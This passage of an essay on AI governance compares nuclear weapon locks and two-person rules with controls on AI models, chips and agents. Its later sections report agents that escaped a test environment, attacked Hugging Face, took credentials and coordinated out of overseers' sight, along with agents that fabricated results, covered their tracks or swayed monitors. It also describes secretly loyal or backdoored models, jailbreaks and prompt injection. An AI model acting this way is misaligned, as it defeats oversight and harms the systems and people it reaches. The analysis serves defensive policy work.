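The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, including a baseball player's salary. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time xAI had a review process, but whoever made the edit got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

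xAI promised three remedies. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every alteration, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Only the first of these would prevent an unauthorized edit. The other two would help people notice one quickly, much as a broken seal reveals tampering in a launch centre. Detection is very useful here because xAI could reverse a bad prompt within hours, whereas nobody can recall a missile. In February, outsiders caught the change by reading the prompt.

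Publication can miss a change, however, because an employee who got around the review could change the prompt Grok actually uses and leave the published copy alone. Someone independent would have to compare the two to rule this out. A stronger control would make the company's servers reject any prompt without a second person's digital signature, which would turn the review from a rule into a lock. The people who run the servers could still bypass this control, so they would need a second approver too.

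xAI itself gave both explanations and promised the better checks. A review process would also do little to stop a change ordered by the head of the company, because the employee and the reviewer both work for him. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved, but an order from Musk is the possibility that a second approver is least able to rule out.

### Removing safeguards and unlocking dangerous functions

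Some people have good reasons to use a model without its usual restrictions. A security researcher, for example, may need it to write an attack to test a defence. The developer has to decide who may have the restrictions removed.

Anthropic runs filters that block answers likely to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It lets some users use models without these output filters. Its staff vet these users manually, checking whether their organization is legitimate, whether it complies with company policy and how well it protects its information. This resembles the Personnel Reliability Program more than a lock, because the protection depends on choosing the right people and continuing to monitor them.

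OpenAI's restrictions on Astra apply only to hacking, an ability the company judged to have reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra widely, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days.

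Those customers cannot use all of the model's capabilities. OpenAI initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to extend access later to people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The same model therefore responds differently to different users, a little like the Category D locks that accepted different codes for different purposes.

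The mechanism is much softer than a coded switch, though. OpenAI combines account permissions with filters, monitoring and training that teaches the model to refuse. In the company's tests of "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a nuclear lock that opened for 8.5 percent of wrong codes would be useless. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten would get through at least once with probability

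1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

or 59 percent. The calculation leaves out the other layers, which may block the answer or flag the account after the first few tries. Those layers do the job that the limit on wrong codes does in a PAL.

OpenAI also added a kind of second approver for the model's own actions. Automatic monitors read Astra's reasoning and stop a task if they detect something unauthorized. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while a task started by another company's software ends. OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, so the always/never problem appears here too.

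All of these figures come from the company. In August, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. Such tests can establish how dangerous a model is and how well it resists misuse, but they would not by themselves show whether the company gives the unrestricted version only to users on its own list.

### Chips that need several signatures

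Computing power may be the best place for a true lock. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models. Chips are physical objects, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and the largest models need thousands of them. Training such a model without them is impractical, so the chips come close to Bellovin's idea of a single mandatory path.

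One proposal is to divide control over starting large training runs among several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Each would hold a key for making digital signatures. A developer would tell them about a planned run, and each would sign if it approved. The chips would check the signatures and start the run only if every party had signed.

Sastry and colleagues cite PALs as a precedent, describing them as systems that "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a nuclear weapon. This description merges the coded lock with the two-person rule. One person who knows the whole code can open a PAL, and splitting the code doesn't prevent this if one person learns both halves.

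The difference matters because a coded lock fails if its code leaks, while a two-person rule can fail if both people make the same mistake or answer to the same boss. The chip proposal would have both weaknesses, since a thief could steal the signing keys and the signatories could all believe the same misleading description of a training run.

Multi-party signing would also change who is in charge, which PALs never did. No regulator or foreign government holds part of a PAL code, but multi-party signing would let outsiders stop the head of an AI company, and perhaps the head of a government. The nuclear precedent supports the claim that a government can build coded locks into powerful equipment, but it gives much less support to the idea that leaders will accept a lock when others hold the keys.

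Dividing control makes it harder for one reckless actor to go ahead alone, but Sastry and colleagues warn that it could also put "enormous power in the hands of every party" that can veto a project. If five parties must all sign, and each independently approves 95 percent of harmless projects, only about 77 percent of those projects (0.95⁵) would get all five signatures. A threshold scheme that required four of the five signatures would block far fewer harmless projects, but it would also let a project proceed over one party's objection.

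The signatories would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but the details could be commercially or militarily sensitive. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Sastry and colleagues think these might help but want more research. They call this family of controls "highly speculative" and suggest that multi-party signing may be justified only in extreme circumstances.

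Sastry and colleagues also describe a milder approach that needs no new chips. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could cap each customer's use and require evidence of safety, such as an audit, before allowing more. Because a cloud company profits when customers use more, the researchers would prefer regulators to set the conditions and the company only to enforce them.

### Licences and guarantee processors

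Two later reports explain how a chip might enforce such rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence that unlocks a fixed amount of computing. A meter on the chip tracks how much has been used, for example by counting clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator obtains another licence.

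The design guards against several ways of cheating. The issuer signs each licence, and the chip verifies the signature using information stored in memory that nobody can alter. A serial number keeps an operator from using the same licence twice. A device number ties each licence to a single chip, so a leaked licence would unlock only that chip, unlike a code that many weapons share.

Parts of this technology already exist. Intel sells licences that unlock certain functions on some of its chips, and many computers check that their basic software is genuine before they start. The harder problem is that the owner of an AI chip may be the attacker, with physical possession of the lock and unlimited time to break it. O'Gara and colleagues list protecting chips against tampering and managing licences for hundreds of thousands of them as open problems. They also leave open how several parties could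 issue licences jointly.

AI companies would worry about reliability as much as the Joint Chiefs did. If a cluster had 100,000 chips and each wrongly shut itself down once every ten years (assumed figures), the operator would face about 27 false shutdowns a day.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would monitor everything that passed in and out of the chip and could block work that broke a set of rules. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both. If someone tried to open it, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The most modern PALs protect a warhead in much the same way.

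A guarantee processor could also address OpenAI's complaint that weights must be decrypted for use. It could encrypt the weights before they left the chip, so that only approved chips could decrypt them. A thief who copied the file could not run it. This is probably the closest of the proposals to a permissive action link, because the lock would travel with the thing it protects.

The chip's owner or a group of states could write the rules, and the devices could require several states to approve a large training run. To keep the rules current, each processor might stop its chip from working unless it installed an update about every three months. Whoever controlled the updates would have great power over the world's AI computing, which is one reason Petrie and colleagues want the whole design open to inspection. They are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect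 early versions to compromise on security. Meanwhile, manufacturers still produce large numbers of chips without such a device.

### Protection against the people in charge

Most controls that companies have described are meant to stop thieves, careless employees and malicious customers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about the threat from the people who run AI companies, governments and armed forces. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI much more advanced than today's to seize control of a country.

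A leader who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who may refuse. AI systems that replaced them might obey the leader without question. This would remove a safeguard like the one nuclear forces have in officers and crews who can still refuse an order. The report also describes the risks that someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to the leader while it appeared to serve its users, or that a few people could keep the most powerful abilities for themselves.

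The authors therefore want security that holds even against "the most senior insiders". They recommend the following measures for AI developers:

- Require several people's permission to use a model without safeguards, or avoid training such models at all.
- Give different human teams control of different stages of development, even after AI can do the work.
- Have more than one person review all the code used to build a model.
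- Require approval from more people for projects that use more computing power.
- Record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places and check it regularly.
- Let independent auditors examine the model, its training data and its code for secret loyalties.

Each measure covers a gap in another. A fingerprint of the weights would reveal any later change to them, but it would still match if someone had already trained a secret loyalty into the model. Only the reviews and audits could catch that. Under the proposal, a team of testers would also try to defeat all the controls together, a broader test than Sandia's hardware-only tests of nuclear locks.

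The report proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers in the ordinary chain of command or require approval from several senior officials, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. American nuclear command has no such check on the president.

A powerful leader could abolish the controls. Davidson and his co-authors accept that this is a real risk, but reply that some measures are hard for one side to remove, such as a contract between a government and an AI company, and that many people seize power only when they see an easy opportunity. The second argument is stronger. Nixon's and Trump's subordinates could only improvise when they feared a reckless order, whereas a rule already in place would at least force a leader to break it openly.

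Restricting access to a model also involves a tradeoff. If only a few people can use its most dangerous functions, fewer people can steal or misuse them, but those few gain an advantage over everyone else. The report suggests giving powerful hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems, while several parties monitor their use. OpenAI's plan for Astra follows roughly that order. It leaves open who outside the company monitors OpenAI's own executives and staff.

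Governments have so far asked AI companies for little in the way of locks or dual control. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The auditor could test claims that now rest on the companies' word, and the board committee could in principle overrule a chief executive. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the executives these controls are meant to check can decide whether to keep them.

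## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear warhead is a single object that does nothing on its own, and no government has used one in war since 1945. An AI model is a file that people can copy and run all day, and it may take steps that nobody asked for. Constant use only changes where a lock has to go, and so does copying, as long as the company keeps the model's weights secret. The nuclear precedent has little to offer in other cases, especially when the weights are public, when a harmful task looks ordinary, or when a company's leaders control both the lock and the people who oversee it.

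### Copies of the weights

A stolen warhead is still locked by its PAL, and the thief has only one. Someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as he likes, and the company may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. When he runs the model on his own machines, he doesn't need an account that the company could close, and his requests don't pass through the company's filters.

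The stolen model may still refuse dangerous requests, because its training to refuse is part of the weights, but that training is easy to undo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes research in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. A file has no equivalent of a modern PAL's response to tampering, because a thief who ruins one copy can start again with another.

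*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes guarding against unauthorised copying of model weights. The draft standard aims to protect AI companies against the most capable states, which might assign the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to a billion dollars to a single operation. It would keep weights in isolated groups of machines, each inside one building and cut off from the internet. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from sending the weights out over a cable, even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers would require encrypted drives.

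Stealing the weights would then be more like removing a bomb from a storage site, since someone would have to carry them past other people. The standard also requires two people to authorize critical operations on the weights and applies a two-person rule in rooms where staff can reach them. The nuclear precedent fits quite well here, although the controls are outside the model rather than built into it.

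This protection would be expensive. Keeping the weights in one building might make it impossible to train a model across several data centres. The draft's speculative workaround is to carry drives between sites once a day. The isolated network is also meant for training and internal use, so it suits only a company whose model is worth more for its own research than as a product.

The chips that decrypt the weights would also need protection. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that isolate the decrypted weights from the rest of the computer and resist physical attack. They note that commercial security designs don't yet cover physical attacks and that such features take years to develop. The task force behind the draft hopes to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

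None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights. By 2025, according to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people could run smaller ones on ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Locking up one company's weights may therefore keep an ability scarce for only a few months. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to repair vulnerable systems, but a PAL offers much more, because a thief who can't unlock a stolen bomb can't download a similar one four months later.

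Gomes would move the control to the chips, which could check and record what people run on them. This would cover public models too, but only on chips with the necessary features. Older chips would remain in use, and smugglers can move new ones. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

Better algorithms also make control over chips less effective. Sastry and colleagues note that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, and that some specialized models never needed much. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years, according to figures Gomes cites. Locks on large clusters could still restrict the most advanced models of the day, which few organizations can afford to train,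 but they would do little to restrict older models that are already dangerous.

### Thirty thousand agents at work

Dual control adds little work when the sensitive act is rare. A missile crew might never receive a real launch order, so it makes sense for two officers to give their full attention to any that arrives. But AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human guidance, take sensitive actions all the time.

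Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Suppose that each took ten consequential actions an hour and that two people had to spend one minute each on every action. Both of these figures are assumptions. The workload would be

30,000 × 10 × 2 minutes = 600,000 person-minutes

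or 10,000 person-hours of review every hour. Ten thousand people would have to be reviewing at every moment, day and night. If they worked 40-hour weeks, Anthropic would need about 42,000 of them.

Ten actions an hour may be too low. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each averaged about 45 an hour. Many were probably trivial, but someone would have to decide which ones.

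Reviewers with this much to read would soon stop reading carefully. Human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* says that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, are more likely than beginners to let it proceed without approving each step. They also interrupt it, so this may be a sensible change from checking every step to watching for trouble. But the same habit would defeat a two-person rule, which relies on each approval being a real check.

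A company can avoid most of this work by reserving dual control for a few rare acts, such as exporting weights or removing a model's safeguards. If one in 10,000 of the consequential actions in the example were of this kind, there would be 30 an hour. If two people spent ten minutes each on every action, the reviews would take 10 person-hours every hour. The Air Force is similarly selective, requiring two people in no-lone zones but not everywhere on a base.

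Software has to monitor everything else. At Anthropic, one monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines the agents' records afterwards and selects about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. This filtering makes the workload manageable, but the figures don't show how accurate the monitors are. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed actions it should have blocked.

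With a billion decisions a month, even a very good monitor will miss some harmful ones. If one decision in a million were seriously harmful, a monitor that caught 99 percent of them would still miss ten of the 1,000 each month. It could miss far more if it had the same weaknesses as the agents, which would be another common-cause failure. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, used AI to help analyse the Hugging Face breach. The models he used were similar to those involved in the breach, and the agents' reasoning often swayed them. "It was very credulous," he said of the analysis in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, published in The Indian Express. A monitor that accepted the agents' reasoning half the time would miss 500 harmful decisions a month instead of ten.

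The two-person rule can still apply to AI systems that are in constant use, but a company has to choose in advance which acts are worth two people's time and accept weaker protection for the rest.

### Tasks that look ordinary

That choice is easy with nuclear weapons. A launch order has a fixed format and the right codes, and everyone who receives one knows what it is for. No one has to judge the user's purpose for the PAL to work, because every attempt to arm the weapon requires the code.

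A harmful request to an AI system may be word for word the same as a harmless one. A company's security team and a criminal might both ask a model to find the flaws in a piece of software. A second approver who sees only the request can't tell which of them sent it, and will have to rely on what the AI provider knows about the user.

An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which someone gets data out of a protected system by combining operations that are each authorized. Current chips cannot prevent this. One research design would check the sequence of operations as well as each operation. Another approach would allow only a small set of programs that engineers have verified cannot leak data, alone or together. Either approach would make the system less flexible but easier to check, and so more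 like a nuclear weapon, whose designers can block a single mandatory path.

A missile crew acts only on a message that passes its authentication checks, but an AI model reads instructions and ordinary material in much the same way. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a document or in training data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software and people have examined it, though they admit that the best available methods are not good enough against a skilled attacker.

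Locking the means of doing harm is often easier than recognizing the harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes what an AI system can technically reach from what it has permission to do. For example, a system might be able to read posts on a social media site but have no permission to publish any. The playbook recommends giving each system only the permissions its task requires. Access to the internet, money or other people's accounts is easy to recognize, so a company can require a second person's approval for it.

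Some permissions are too broad for human approval to work as a safeguard. A system that may run any code can do a great deal without its overseer's knowledge, and the playbook says that a person is then practically out of the loop. But many programming agents are useful because they can run code.

A model could cause other harms without special permission. It could give millions of people slightly slanted advice, or put subtle errors into research, while doing only the kinds of tasks its users expect. No code or second key would stop this, because there is no separate act to lock. Developers have to rely on testing, monitoring and training, and they can learn little about these from the history of nuclear locks.

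### Agents that act without authorization

The designers of PALs had to worry about thieves, allies and American soldiers. The warhead itself could not work against its controls, but an AI agent may. It could do so without having aims in the human sense, just by pursuing a task in a way that nobody authorized.

This happened in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Agents in an OpenAI test escaped their environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems over several days, though no person had told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. The Greek news site Newsbeast reported in *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* that OpenAI had accidentally given agents an impossible task,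 which led them to look for ways around the rules.

The agents also obtained secret keys and credentials inside OpenAI. A key that an agent can find protects little better than the Minuteman code did while it was in the launch centre.

The breach was unusually large, but it was not the only one of its kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, and others made up results or tried to cover their tracks. The problem isn't confined to one company, but 44 incidents is not many compared with a billion decisions a month, and the count doesn't show how often such incidents happen.

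*The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that a very capable AI system could manipulate users into granting it more permissions if they do not know enough to judge the request. Requiring two approvers would help less than it seems to if both had to rely on the system's own account of what it was doing, so they would need information from another source.

People may defer to a machine even when it isn't trying to persuade them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an American automated missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted its judgement. Human approval of an AI agent's actions could fail in the same way, especially if the agent is usually right and the approver is in a hurry.

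Developers can respond by treating an agent as an employee who might misbehave. The two-person rule and the Personnel Reliability Program are then better precedents than the PAL, because the Pentagon designed them for people who already have access. Testing a model before use is roughly like screening an officer, and a monitor plays the role of the second officer. Thiergart and colleagues also class misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against foreign states to help against it, but their first draft has no measures specifically for it.

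The comparison with employees is also limited because officers differ from one another, whereas thousands of agents may be copies of the same model. By Newsbeast's account, 688 agents took part in the attack. They clearly did not decide independently. If they had, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining, it would have taken about 688,000 agents to produce that many participants. The agents ran on a couple of closely related models and read one another's messages, so adding more agents of the same kind as watchers would have been a weak safeguard.

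Locks can still keep weights, passwords and internet connections out of an agent's reach. But the researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A PAL works partly because the warhead does not try to bypass it, and an AI developer cannot assume the same of an agent.

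### Replacing the people who can refuse

A nuclear officer can refuse an order, but an AI system that replaced the officer might not. Forethought adds that a leader who had seized power could then replace even his own supporters with AI, so he would not have to keep them satisfied.

Smaller organizations would have fewer people who could object. Anthropic has suggested that companies of 100 people might one day do the work of 10,000 or more. Suppose that one employee in a thousand would refuse to help with an abusive plan or would report it. If 10,000 people had to know about the plan, the chance that at least one of them would object is

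1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99995

or almost certain. With 100 people, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is generous, because employees often wait to see what their colleagues do.

Developers could train the AI itself to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought wants them to write rules that require their models to follow the law. Under these rules, AI that helps build other AI would also refuse to help anyone bypass security or make a model secretly loyal to one person. In principle, such a model could be a better check than an officer, because it has no career to protect and faces no court martial, and because testers could give it thousands of different unlawful orders before anyone relied on it.

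The Hugging Face breach gives some reason for doubt. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test, but with few exceptions they joined in anyway. One that declined called another agent's actions malicious, according to a passage quoted in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. Evidently a model can recognize that an act is unauthorized and still carry it out. However, these agents faced an impossible task in a test of hacking ability, and the episode doesn't show how a model would behave if its developers had trained it specifically to refuse unlawful orders.

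The head of a company could also order a new version of the model without the trained refusal. Forethought describes a less visible method, in which the head tells the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her, and those models pass the loyalty on to their successors. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until a particular condition is met, so the scenario has some experimental basis.

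Control therefore moves to training, where a second person can still object if the company has kept one there. Developers would also depart from nuclear practice by adding a reluctance that the Personnel Reliability Program screens out.

### Leaders who control the lock and its overseers

American nuclear locks gave more power to the president and left his sole authority untouched. He was at least an elected official with a fixed term. AI developers are private companies, and a lock like a PAL would give more power to their executives.

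Suppose a company required the chief executive's approval before anyone could use its most capable model without safeguards. This would stop a thief and a careless engineer, but only the chief executive and the people he chose could then use the model's most dangerous abilities. A more effective lock would make his control over those abilities more secure. If he also appointed the security staff and decided what outsiders could see, nobody would be in a position to find out what he did with them.

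The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI's permission, which shows how much a company can control its overseers. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, who worked on its premises for a total of six days. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. Even so, the researchers' 91-page report revealed a good deal that the public hadn't known, and Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

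One reader in the forum discussion wanted AI companies to give investigators the same access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. METR has asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in a serious incident and analyse their training data. Representative Suhas Subramanyam pointed out that companies don't even have to report such incidents. He has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

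Giving the switch to a government creates a similar problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that if society came to depend on an AI system, anyone who could threaten to shut it down would have power that is easy to abuse. It recommends giving shutdown access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and making that access revocable. Sastry and colleagues add that companies might try to exploit government control over computing power, and that criminals or a misaligned AI system could use a remote switch to disable computers people rely on.

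Dividing control is the most promising answer. Forethought recommends that several independent organizations have access to the most advanced AI, and that governments buy it from more than one company. It also argues that leaders have a selfish reason to agree to such limits now, while none of them knows who would end up in charge. That argument may appeal less to a leader who believes his company is well ahead. Dividing control would also achieve little if the chief executive could appoint or dismiss the people who shared it.

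In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents.

Industry leaders disagree about whether the law should require more. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation, while OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies could pace the technology safely on their own. President Trump rejected new rules. Under Anthropic's plan, outside evaluators could discover and report an executive's misuse of a model, but the company has not said they could stop it.
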